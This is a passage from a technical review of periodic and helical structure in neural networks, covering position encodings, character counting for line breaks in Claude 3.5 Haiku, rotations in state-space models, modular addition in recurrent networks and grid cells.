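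An idealised helix puts position $n$ at $(R\cos\omega n,\ R\sin\omega n,\ hn)$. Moving $m$ positions along it means turning by $\omega m$ and advancing by $hm$, wherever one starts. Commenters on Yedidia's post suggested that this lets a head attend a fixed number of tokens back with the same weights at every position. A straight line would also allow this, but it would have to be very long to keep its points well separated. GPT-2 also rescales each vector to a standard size before attention, so positions that differed mainly in length would be hard to tell apart. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which fits this explanation.

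We can't tell from the shape of the stored vectors how attention uses them. As in the example of the four seasons, the sinusoids may only reflect that nearby positions have similar vectors. The attention weights provide more direct evidence. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that they give GPT-2's attention scores both a sinusoidal and a linear dependence on position, so the periodic part of the vectors does affect the scores. We would still need to change that part in a running model to learn whether GPT-2's predictions depend on it.

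### Do attention heads behave like wavelets?

*Beyond Position* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2024) claims that in models with rotary encoding, training turns attention heads into something like wavelets, each suited to a different scale. The paper bases this on the attention weights of several open models on 500 Wikipedia passages. It treats each head's weights as a signal along token position and applies both Fourier and wavelet transforms.

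Several of their results would hold for almost any signal. For example, an inverse wavelet transform recovers any list of numbers, including random ones, up to rounding error. They report recovering the attention weights this way with an error of around $10^{-7}$ and take this as a sign of a coherent, wavelet-like structure, but weights without that structure would be recovered just as well.

Ruscio and colleagues also find that heads with widely spread attention have power at few frequencies, while heads with concentrated attention have power at many. They conclude that the models have learned to obey the uncertainty principle, the rule that a signal can't be narrow in both position and frequency, but any attention pattern obeys it, learned or not. Attention to a single token is a spike, with equal power at every frequency, while perfectly even attention has power only at frequency zero.

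Their measure of frequency selectivity divides the power at the strongest frequency by the power at all the others. Attention weights are never negative, so no frequency can have more power than frequency zero, where the power is the square of their sum. They don't subtract the mean first, so the measure mostly reflects how evenly a head spreads its attention. This would explain why an untrained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters had a selectivity of 0.757, about the same as the fully trained Llama 3.2 1B at 0.758. During training, Pythia's selectivity fell to 0.230 and then recovered to 0.454. High selectivity is therefore not a sign that heads have learned to specialise.

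The most promising evidence comes from shortening the input. Ruscio and colleagues kept half the tokens and measured how much a head's wavelet coefficients changed, with 0 meaning no change. The change was 0.038 for a Llama model with rotary encoding, 0.141 for GPT-2, 0.507 for BERT and 0.627 for T5. They attribute the difference to rotary encoding, but the models also differ in size, training data and architecture, and BERT and the T5 encoder can attend to later tokens. They also list GPT-2 as having no positional encoding, although it has learned position vectors.

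The numbers for Pythia 6.9B are inconsistent as well. Its sensitivity to shortening is 0.062 in the comparison of model sizes but 0.740 at the final checkpoint in the analysis of training. In the latter analysis, sensitivity rose from 0.523 before training, so by that measure training made the heads less stable under changes of scale. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the model's strategies more brittle, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim. A head can also have low sensitivity without analysing anything at several scales. If it puts nearly all its attention on the first token, its coefficients will be similar for long and short inputs.

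Some heads attend locally and others globally, which agrees with the work on Gemma and Llama. But a family of wavelets consists of stretched copies of one short wave, and these measurements don't show that the heads' attention patterns share a shape. Rotary encoding doesn't provide such a family by itself, because its cosines don't weaken as the tokens get farther apart. *Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context* (2025) expresses rotary encoding as a wavelet transform, but only at one fixed scale, and the transform runs across the coordinates of a single token's vector instead of along the text.

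## Counting characters on a rippled curve

Positional encodings represent the positions of tokens, but some predictions depend on the number of characters in a line. In emails, source code and court rulings with a fixed line width, a new line starts when the next word won't fit on the current one. A language model has to predict these line breaks from tokens of different lengths, with no label for how many characters each contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their employer Anthropic, does this.

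The model's count of characters lies on a curve that looks like a helix, and there is good evidence that the model uses this curve. The curve's ripples seem to come from packing 150 values into about six dimensions. Nothing in the computation that Gurnee and colleagues describe repeats at the ripples' frequencies.

### Six dimensions for 150 counts

The experiments used ordinary prose, rewrapped at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability at every width. The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own. This count is the horizontal axis for all the waves in the curve. It differs from token position because tokens vary in length.

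Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream over many tokens for each character count from 1 to 150, then applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95 percent of the variance. The averages form a twisting curve like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twisting curve in the next three.

A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the model represents the count on a straight line. A linear probe can fit this well if the count rises steadily along just one direction, as it does along the axis of a helix.

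Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. In the first, the researchers deleted the leading principal components of the averages from one early layer, and deleted random directions for comparison. Deleting the components raised the loss sharply where the next token was a newline and hardly changed it elsewhere. The second, more precise intervention used a text with lines limited to 50 characters, ending in "element with atomic number 13, also called". That last line has 42 characters, and "aluminum." needs ten more with its space, so Haiku predicts a newline. In three early layers and at the last two tokens, the researchers subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count. Making this substitution within the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

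The substitution is better evidence than the deletion because it shows that moving along the curve changes the model's behaviour as a different character count would. Deleting directions shows only that something in them matters for newlines.

### Where the ripples come from

As two counts move apart, the cosine similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then becomes positive again. If each vector were similar only to those for nearby counts, the similarity would fall to zero and stay there. In signal processing, such ripples on either side of a peak are called ringing. They appear when a sharp shape is built from too few frequencies or dimensions.

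Gurnee and colleagues explain it with a toy model. Place 150 points around a circle and give each a vector of length 1 that is similar to its neighbours' vectors and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. The table of dot products is circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves, and each eigenvalue is the strength of one frequency in the peak of similarity. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These are the constant vector and a cosine and sine at each of frequencies 1 and 2. (Unlike PCA, the toy model keeps the constant.)

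When the peak is very narrow, all the low frequencies have nearly the same strength. After the projection, the similarity between two points separated by an angle $\theta$ is then about

$$s(\theta) = \frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}.$$

| Angle between points | Constant | $2\cos\theta$ | $2\cos2\theta$ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 36° | 1 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
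| 72° | 1 | 0.62 | −1.62 | 0 |
| 104.5° | 1 | −0.50 | −1.75 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 1 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 180° | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0.20 |

At 104.5 degrees, the three terms add up to −1.25. In the original 150 dimensions, the higher frequencies added about +1.25 there, which made the similarity zero. The projection discards those frequencies, so the similarity becomes negative. On the opposite side of the circle, the remaining terms have a positive sum that the higher frequencies had cancelled, so the similarity rises again to 0.20.

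A broader peak has less power at high frequencies, so the projection loses less. If the original similarity is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, the dip is −0.22 and the rebound 0.17. The same relationship appears in Haiku's layers. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues compare probes trained after each of the first four layers and find that the peaks get narrower and the ripples higher with each layer.

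The ripples result from keeping neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish. Suppose a model must store 150 values as vectors no longer than 1. If it spaces them along a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbours are 0.013 apart. Around a circle, they are 0.042 apart. If it divides the length equally among waves of frequencies 1, 2 and 3, which takes six dimensions, they are 0.090 apart. The faster waves increase the spacing because they change more with each added character. A fast wave alone would separate neighbours even better, but it would give identical vectors to counts a full cycle apart.

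Ringing can arise without anyone putting sinusoids in. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 particles on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest. The particles settled into a rippled curve whose similarities had two rings. The same kind of ripple appears in the helix of GPT-2's position vectors. So a rippled similarity table is evidence of many ordered values in a small space, but by itself is weak evidence about the algorithm that uses them.

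### Rotating the curve to find the end of the line

To compute how much room is left on a line, the model has to compare the current character count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores on a second curve at the newline tokens. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads make this comparison. A boundary head's query and key matrices rotate the curves so that the count at the current token lines up with a slightly larger line width at the newline. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full.

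The researchers checked this by passing probe vectors for the counts and widths through the head's weights. In the residual stream, each count's vector was most similar to the vector for the equal width, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. In the boundary head, each count's vector best matched that of a somewhat larger width, with a similarity close to 1. A random head from the same layer produced almost no pattern.

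One fixed rotation can serve every line width because, as with sinusoidal position vectors, adding $m$ characters turns each cosine and sine pair by a fixed angle $w_f m$, where $w_f$ is the angle per character at frequency $f$. A single matrix can therefore move the whole curve $m$ places along itself, as the appendix shows for the toy circle. On such an ideal curve, the match between count $i$ and line width $k$ is

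$$\sum_f A_f \cos\big(w_f(i+m-k)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $m$ characters remain. The formula has the same form as the attention score in rotary encoding, but here training chose the waves, and the distance is in characters.

The Fourier structure helps the algorithm most by allowing a matrix to slide the curve along itself. Ringing alone would not guarantee such a matrix. According to the appendix, a generic rippled curve like the one from the particle simulation doesn't have one, but Haiku's curve does, at least approximately. Sine and cosine components also fit Haiku's curve well, explaining at most 10 percent less variance than the same number of principal components. They can't fit it perfectly because the model represents high counts more coarsely than low ones, whereas a sinusoid has the same period throughout.

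A straight line would be much worse for this comparison because it would reduce the count and the width to single numbers. A head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising with the count instead of peaking where the two nearly match. Ripples in the attention scores could in principle direct attention to newlines of the wrong width, but Gurnee and colleagues say that the softmax suppresses these weaker matches.

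A single boundary head can't reliably distinguish how many characters are left, because its output can be nearly the same with 5 left as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs forms another curve that separates all the values. Two principal components capture 92 percent of the variance in this curve. Deleting them mainly damages newline predictions, and replacing the number of characters left changes the model's decision about "aluminum."

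Late in the model, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, without involving any waves. On real text, such a boundary gave an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a random position that needs a newline scores higher than a random one that doesn't in 91 percent of comparisons.

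### How the count is made

Haiku builds the curve by estimating the count afresh at every token from the attention patterns of several heads. This is the clearest reason not to call the curve an oscillator, which would advance by a fixed angle at each step.

Each counting head in the first layer attends to the previous newline for some number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens, and during that time its output favours character counts from 5 to 20. Once the newline gets no attention, the line must have about eight tokens, and the output favours counts around 40. In effect, the head multiplies the number of tokens by a typical token length, then adjusts the estimate down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long.

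The output of each of these heads lies almost along a single line, and only their sum forms a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The second layer refines the first layer's estimate.

This account led to a way of fooling the model. Some of the heads that attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a block in a listing of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text, without changing the line length, drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of 180 two-character sequences tried, most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that had a large effect looked like code or delimiters. It is not obvious why a mechanism that advanced steadily with each character would fail on those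 sequences in particular.

In modular addition, the task itself is periodic, so a full turn of the circle should return to the same number. Character counts in a line of text don't repeat this way, so any similarity between distant counts is interference. The waves are still useful because they separate neighbouring counts and let a head shift the curve with one matrix. But the interventions removed or replaced the whole subspace, so they don't show that any single frequency has a separate function.

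### The same curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the analysis on open-weight models, using lines of 150 characters. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B all had a curve that turned steadily in the first two principal components. The fitted periods were 154.7, 154.2 and 155.1 characters, which agree closely but are also almost exactly the length of the range that T-Tech analysed. Fitting a smooth curve that bends round once over the available data will produce a period of about that length, whether or not the curve would repeat beyond it.

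Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, also found a period of about 155 characters in Llama 3.1 8B, before using an idealised version of the curve to train the model. If the activations followed a repeating circle, the curve would begin a second turn after 155 characters. When they extended the counts to 300, it did not do so in the three dimensions they had fitted, and the share of variance that an ideal helix explained fell from 0.69 to 0.18. The 155 is therefore much more likely to reflect the range of the data than a clock with that period in the model. Rerunning the PCA on counts up to 80 and up to 300 would show whether the fitted period changes with the range.

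Deletion experiments gave another reason not to equate the helix with the mechanism. With lines of 150 characters, removing the top three principal components raised the average error in the position of the line break from 7.6 characters to 22.5, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Todd and colleagues also removed a fitted helix, defined by probes for the count and for its sine and cosine at a period of 155, with little effect at widths up to 150. Both sets of directions look like a helix when plotted, but the model depends much more on the principal components. The probes probably found directions that are good for reading the count but don't contain most of what the later layers use.

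In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found similar geometry in Llama 3.1 70B on a different task, in which the model reads several random strings of equal length and has to predict where the next one ends. Three attention heads compare the current position with the length of the earlier strings, and their queries and keys lie on matching curves that also show ringing. Swapping the activations at the closing delimiters of the earlier strings made the model end the next one at the swapped length. That experiment locates the length information, but the evidence for the curves is observational.

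### A possible helix in conversations

A forum report on a small Llama model makes a much weaker case because it lacks a mechanism or an intervention. It examines whether the model tracks its place in a conversation by moving round a circle, since user and assistant turns alternate. It uses 50 generated conversations, each with five rounds of one user turn and one assistant turn. Tokens were assigned phases rising from 0 to 0.5 through the user's turn and from 0.5 to 1 through the assistant's.

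Probes for the phase worked about as well as probes for its sine and cosine. The author took a Fourier transform of each principal component over each round and looked for pairs of components that consistently had waves at one cycle per round, a quarter of a cycle apart. The best pair, the fifth and seventh components at layer 12, arranged the tokens in a noisy ellipse ordered by phase. The author concluded that a helix at least approximates the representation. The linear probe's predictions also showed a wavy pattern, but the author left open whether it was real, an artefact of the procedure or too weak to be statistically significant.

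The report has one real control. The author shuffled the activations among the tokens while keeping the phase labels in place, then reran the probes and the search for pairs. The probes did no better than guessing the average, and even the best pair produced only noise. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the turn and that the ellipse doesn't come merely from picking the best of many pairs.

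Shuffling can't distinguish a circle from other smooth changes, though, because it destroys them all. Suppose one component climbs steadily through each round and another is highest in the middle. Both have most of their power at one cycle per round, and their waves at that frequency are a quarter of a cycle apart, so the search would select them. Plotted against each other, they form an arch, which is hard to tell from an ellipse in noisy data. It would help to check whether the end of one round lies close to the start of the next, as it would on a circle but not on this arch.

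Rotary encoding is another possible source of the wave. The rounds varied in length, but the author notes that they may have been similar enough for the analysis to pick up one of the encoding's fixed frequencies. The report includes no intervention, but the author suggests rotating the activations towards the end of a turn to see whether the model finishes sooner.

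## Oscillating modes and periodic units in recurrent networks

The state of a recurrent network can oscillate by rotating through a fixed angle at each update. The eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix give the oscillation's period and how long it lasts. Other units in recurrent networks have activations that vary periodically with the value of a number or with position in a room, which doesn't require anything to oscillate over time.

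### Decay and period

Take the linear recurrence $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$ and switch off the input. If the state starts along an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, every step multiplies it by $\lambda$. Such an eigenvector is a mode of the network. Writing $\lambda = r e^{i\omega}$ separates the shrinking from the turning:

$$\lambda^n = r^n e^{i\omega n}.$$

The size $r^n$ falls to $1/e$, about 37 percent, after $-1/\ln r$ steps. The angle $\omega n$ completes a turn every $2\pi/\omega$ steps.

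Suppose $r = 0.99$ and the period is 10. The mode then turns 36 degrees per step and decays over 99.5 steps, so it completes about ten cycles before falling to 37 percent. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs, $re^{i\omega}$ and $re^{-i\omega}$, and in suitable coordinates the pair acts on a plane as

$$0.99\begin{pmatrix}\cos 36° & -\sin 36°\\ \sin 36° & \cos 36°\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.801 & -0.582\\ 0.582 & 0.801\end{pmatrix}.$$

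| Eigenvalue | Decay time in steps | Period in steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.5 | none | Fades slowly |
| −0.99 | 99.5 | 2 | Changes sign at every step |
| 0.99, turned by 36° | 99.5 | 10 | Completes about ten cycles while fading |
| 0.5, turned by 36° | 1.4 | 10 | Almost gone before one cycle ends |

When the input is restored, a mode acts as a filter that multiplies the size of an input wave $e^{i\theta t}$ by $1/|1 - \lambda e^{-i\theta}|$. For the mode above, this factor is 100 when the input has a period of 10, but only 1.6 when the input is constant. Random input contains all frequencies about equally, so this mode would turn it into a signal with a spectral peak near ten steps. A mode with no rotation could show a peak at the same place if the text repeated every ten tokens. Shuffling the input would remove the peak caused by repetition in the text, but not the one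 caused by the mode's rotation.

### Keeping count with rotations

Eigenvalues also limit what a linear recurrent model can keep track of. The simplest test is parity, in which the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Most recent linear models, including the Mamba family of state-space models, let the matrix $A$ depend on the current token. A model can then solve parity with a single number that starts at 1, changes sign at every 1 in the string and stays the same at every 0. The sign change requires an eigenvalue of −1, but the original Mamba allows only eigenvalues between 0 and 1.

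Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that a linear recurrent model with finite precision and a fixed number of layers can solve parity at every length only if some token gives at least one layer an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Their proof considers an endless run of ones, for which the correct answer alternates at every step. If all the eigenvalues for that token are real and non-negative, the state eventually settles or grows without alternating, and finite precision makes later steps indistinguishable. Keeping a running total and having the output layer check whether it is odd would also fail, because the total would outgrow any fixed number of digits.

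A negative eigenvalue lets the state alternate between two values, which is not enough to count in threes. A second layer can use this alternation to make a cycle of four, a third can make a cycle of eight, and so on. Grazzi and colleagues prove that for any cycle length that is not a power of two, some product of a layer's matrices must have an eigenvalue with a nonzero imaginary part. A rotation by 120 degrees has such eigenvalues and returns the state to its starting point after three steps.

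They tested this by widening the allowed range of eigenvalues in Mamba and DeltaNet. They trained the models on sequences of up to 40 items and evaluated them on sequences of 40 to 256 items. The table gives the best score from three runs, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
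| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

DeltaNet's success at modular arithmetic looks surprising, because each of its matrices has only real eigenvalues. Its matrix is $I - \beta kk^\top$, which rescales the state along one direction $k$ chosen by the token. With $\beta = 2$ and $k$ of length 1, the matrix is a reflection, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Two reflections in a row can make a rotation:

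$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product turns the plane by 90 degrees, and its eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$. Examining the eigenvalues of each token's matrix separately would miss this rotation. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to put a rotation into a single update of Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent layer in several recent large language models. The layer already multiplies a DeltaNet matrix by a diagonal one, so allowing negative diagonal entries supplies the second reflection.

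Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mamba-3* that early state-space models had complex eigenvalues, which designers later dropped because they didn't seem to help with language. Their model brings them back by rotating pairs of state coordinates through an angle computed from each token, which is equivalent to rotary encoding with variable angles. The angle between two tokens is then the sum of the angles contributed by the tokens along the way. In a string of bits, for example, each one can add 180 degrees and each zero can add nothing.

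The rotation angle must depend on the token. Mamba-3 scored 100 percent on parity, but 1.6 percent with ordinary fixed angles and 2.3 percent without rotation, on a scale where guessing scores zero. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) found the same for counting modulo 3, where variable angles scored 95 percent and fixed angles 0.9 percent. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) shows that a fixed rotation can count modulo $m$ when every item is a one. It fails when the input also contains zeros, because it counts every step and can't skip them. Combining a fixed rotation in one layer with input-dependent, non-negative eigenvalues in another doesn't help.

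A Fourier transform along the recurrent step can miss an eigenvalue that the model uses, depending on the input. On a string of ones, the parity state alternates, so its spectrum has a sharp peak at a period of two steps. On random, equally likely bits, each new bit leaves the state at 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever it was before. The sequence of states then looks like coin tosses, and its expected power is the same at every frequency, so the spectrum doesn't reveal the eigenvalue of −1, even though the model uses it on both inputs and does the task perfectly.

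Rotations that share their eigenvectors are also limited because applying them in a different order gives the same result. According to *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026), all of Mamba-3's rotations share a fixed set of complex eigenvectors. That suits addition, but a single such layer can't track a series of permutations, where the order matters. The modified Kimi layer can rotate in different planes for different tokens, and Siems and colleagues prove that one such layer can track any series of permutations of four items.

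### Removing the rotation from a language model

Parity is an artificial task, and a language model may use its rotations for something else. Liang and Song tested this in Mamba-3 models with 1.5 billion parameters by setting the rotation angles to zero. In one version, this raised perplexity on long books from 20.6 to 851 at a context of 64,000 tokens. Reversing every rotation raised it to 1,527. Shuffling the decay rates among the states while leaving the rotations intact raised it only to 125.

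These models depend on their rotations, but models trained without rotation can predict text almost as well. Liang and Song also trained models from scratch with and without rotation. At 444 million parameters, rotation lowered perplexity on web text only from 12.68 to 12.60, although it raised the average score on a set of long-document tasks from 10.6 to 13.2. At 187 million parameters, the long-document scores were about equal. Networks trained without rotation evidently learn other ways to do most of what rotation does.

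Another experiment suggests why the deletion did so much damage. Mamba-3 rotates information both when writing it into the state and when reading it out. On the last 100 tokens of a long text, removing the rotation only from writing multiplied perplexity by 9, and removing it only from reading multiplied it by 12, but removing it from both just doubled it. A large part of the harm therefore came from a mismatch between the two operations.

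Liang and Song propose that rotation keeps new information from piling up in the same direction as old information. Deleting the rotation raised the average cosine similarity between the stored state and each update from 0.29 to 0.47 in the same model. That fits their proposal, but the deletions removed all frequencies at once, so they don't show that any particular period matters.

### Nonlinear networks

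A nonlinear network can count without a special eigenvalue. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), ordinary recurrent networks trained on strings of 16 items counted perfectly modulo 3 at length 64 in all five runs, while accuracy in one run of Mamba fell from 100 to 57 percent. The nonlinearity can push a slightly wrong state back towards the nearest correct one, which a linear recurrence cannot do.

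Eigenvalues still describe a nonlinear network near a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. With constant input $x$, a fixed point satisfies $h^* = \varphi(Wh^* + Ux)$. If the state is off by a small amount $\delta$, the next step changes that error to approximately

$$\delta_{t} = J\,\delta_{t-1}, \qquad J = \mathrm{diag}\big(\varphi'(Wh^* + Ux)\big)\,W.$$

The matrix $J$ is $W$ with each row multiplied by the slope of $\varphi$ at the corresponding unit's operating point. Its eigenvalues give local decay times and periods, as those of $A$ do in a linear model.

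The weight matrix alone can wrongly predict whether a recurrent network sustains an oscillation. For example, suppose a network has two units with $\varphi = \tanh$, and $W$ rotates their state by 36 degrees and enlarges it by 5 percent at each step. At $h^* = 0$ the slope of tanh is 1, so small disturbances grow and rotate with a period of ten steps until tanh flattens and stops their growth. If a constant input instead pushes both units to an activity of 0.8, the slope falls to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The eigenvalues of the linearized update then shrink from 1.05 to 0.38 in size, and disturbances die out within a few steps.

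Even the correct eigenvalues can mislead when the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. Mathematicians call such matrices non-normal. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 1\\ 0 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}^{n} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9^n & n\,0.9^{n-1}\\ 0 & 0.9^n\end{pmatrix}.$$

A linear recurrence with the transition matrix [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.9]] has two eigenvalues of 0.9, which suggests steady decay. But if the state starts at (0, 1), its first coordinate rises to 3.9 after nine or ten steps before it decays. In a short recording, this rise and fall could be mistaken for half of a slow oscillation. Liang and Song analyse the same effect in a critically damped version of Mamba-3, where the decay is multiplied by a factor proportional to time. That version scored about 0.3 percent on counting modulo 3.

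The overdamped version, which also has only real eigenvalues, did equally badly on parity and counting but scored 82 percent on modular arithmetic. This is possibly because its matrices can have different eigenvectors, so a product of several could rotate the state even though no single matrix does.

### A recurrent network that adds modulo 113

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 256 tanh units on the addition task that Nanda and colleagues had given to a transformer, using the same share of the possible pairs for training. After about 4,000 passes through the data, the network added the remaining pairs correctly.

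Six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) dominated the embeddings, all three hidden states and the output weights. These frequencies are measured over token values, so they are unrelated to the period of a recurrent mode. The network updates only three times per problem, too few for much oscillation from step to step.

The weights also had low rank, meaning that only a few directions in each matrix mattered. Keeping twelve directions in each of the embedding, input and output matrices was enough for perfect accuracy, while the matrix that connects one hidden state to the next needed 32. In the output matrix, the twelve directions formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency, as expected if every frequency needs a sine and a cosine. Keeping only the other directions reduced accuracy to 0.885 percent, the rate for guessing at random among 113 answers. With larger training sets, the network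 used six to eight frequencies, and the rank of the input and output matrices was always twice the number of frequencies.

Rangamani then removed frequencies from the output matrix, first one at a time and then cumulatively.

| Frequency removed | Accuracy without it alone | Accuracy without it and those above |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
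| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% |

Removing any single frequency hardly affected accuracy, whereas in the transformer each such deletion had raised the loss considerably. The two results are compatible, because a narrower lead for the right answer raises the loss well before it lowers accuracy. The last steps of the table also make sense, because with a single frequency the right answer leads by only 0.15 percent. The waves in Rangamani's network fit exact sines and cosines of $a+b$ with errors of 0.3 to 1.7 percent, which are more than enough to hide a lead that small.

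Rangamani concludes that the network adds by the circle algorithm found in the transformer, and calls the account complete. The final hidden state contains the sines and cosines of $a+b$, and the deletions show that the output depends on them. But the study doesn't show how the network multiplies the waves for $a$ and $b$. In the networks studied by He and colleagues, the even part of a neuron's response does this, but tanh has no even part around zero. A constant shift from a bias or the "=" token would give it one. Without tracing the multiplication, we can't tell whether the network multiplies coordinates as in the Clock or uses something closer to the Pizza's midpoint.

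### Grid cells

Grid cells, which are neurons in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex, have activity that repeats across the floor of a room, much as activity in the networks for modular addition repeats along the number line. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many points that form a hexagonal lattice. Neighbouring grid cells belong to modules, whose members have the same lattice shifted by different amounts. Another kind of neuron, the place cell, typically fires when the animal is at a single spot in a small room.

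A grid cell's firing is regular in space, so it need not be rhythmic in time. If the cell's firing points are 50 centimetres apart, an animal running along a row of them at 25 centimetres per second makes the cell fire every two seconds. At twice the speed, the cell fires every second. On a winding path it fires irregularly, and when the animal stands still the lattice of firing points produces no rhythm. Some early models, however, explained the lattice by interference between oscillations inside the cell. Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024), in *Learning Grid Cells by Predictive Coding*, note that later versions of these models needed an unrealistic number of oscillating networks.

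Most researchers now think that grid cells help with path integration, which means working out one's position by adding up one's movements. Waves across the floor suit this task for the same reason they suited Haiku's character counts. Moving by $\Delta x$ rotates a wave's sine and cosine pair by $k\cdot\Delta x$. The vector $k$ gives the wave's direction and frequency, so for a given wave the rotation depends only on the movement, much as Mamba-3's depends on the token.

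Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a review of two decades of theory, describe a stronger version of this argument. Require that one matrix $W(\Delta x)$ update the whole code $g$ correctly from every position:

$$g(x+\Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\,g(x).$$

Two movements lead to the same place in either order, so their matrices commute on the code and can share eigenvectors. Making two movements in a row multiplies their eigenvalues, so each eigenvalue is an exponential function of the displacement $\Delta x$. If the activity neither grows nor decays with distance, the eigenvalue must be $e^{ik\cdot\Delta x}$. The code then consists of a few waves, and three waves whose directions are 60 degrees apart add up to a hexagonal lattice.

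A nonlinear network can also hold such a code constant over time. In the networks of *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2023), every position on the floor corresponds to a fixed point when the velocity is zero. These fixed points form a sheet, and a small step along it reaches another fixed point. The network linearised at a fixed point therefore has two eigenvalues equal to 1, one for each direction across the floor. Both have zero angle, so these modes do not oscillate in time, even though the units are periodic in space.

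### Networks that learned grids

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks to compute coordinates from a series of movements. According to Dorrell and Whittington, some units developed lattices and others stripes, but the lattices were often square. In the same year, Banino and colleagues found lattice-like units in a larger navigation system trained by trial and error. These units appeared in a layer trained with heavy dropout, which switches off units at random. Sorscher and colleagues later raised the concern that they were no more like grid cells than low-pass filtered noise is. Such noise has bumps of a typical size and spacing, and when only a few fit in a room, some arrangements will look hexagonal by chance.

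Sorscher and colleagues got much cleaner hexagons in a standard recurrent network trained to predict the activity of simulated place cells instead of coordinates. The shape of the place cells' responses was crucial. Each had a central bump surrounded by a ring of negative activity, formed by subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one.

The ring gives the target a preferred wavelength. If the two Gaussians have equal volume and widths $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_I$, the size of the target's Fourier transform at spatial frequency $k$ is

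$$e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}, \qquad\text{with its peak at}\qquad k^2 = \frac{4\ln(\sigma_I/\sigma_E)}{\sigma_I^2-\sigma_E^2}.$$

A plain Gaussian has only the first term, which is largest at $k=0$, so it favours no wavelength. The similarity between two places depends almost entirely on the distance between them, so the principal components of the place-cell activity are approximately waves. The components with the most variance have $k$ near the peak. For example, ignoring the walls, widths of 20 and 40 centimetres favour waves about 131 centimetres long. Halving both widths would halve the wavelength.

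This determines the size of the pattern but not its shape, because stripes, squares and hexagons can all be built from waves of one length. Hexagons arise because activity cannot be negative, so each unit's pattern needs an added constant that raises its lowest point to zero. Hexagons need the least added activity. For patterns scaled to a variance of 1, the constant is 1.22 for the best hexagonal lattice, 1.41 for stripes and 2 for a square lattice.

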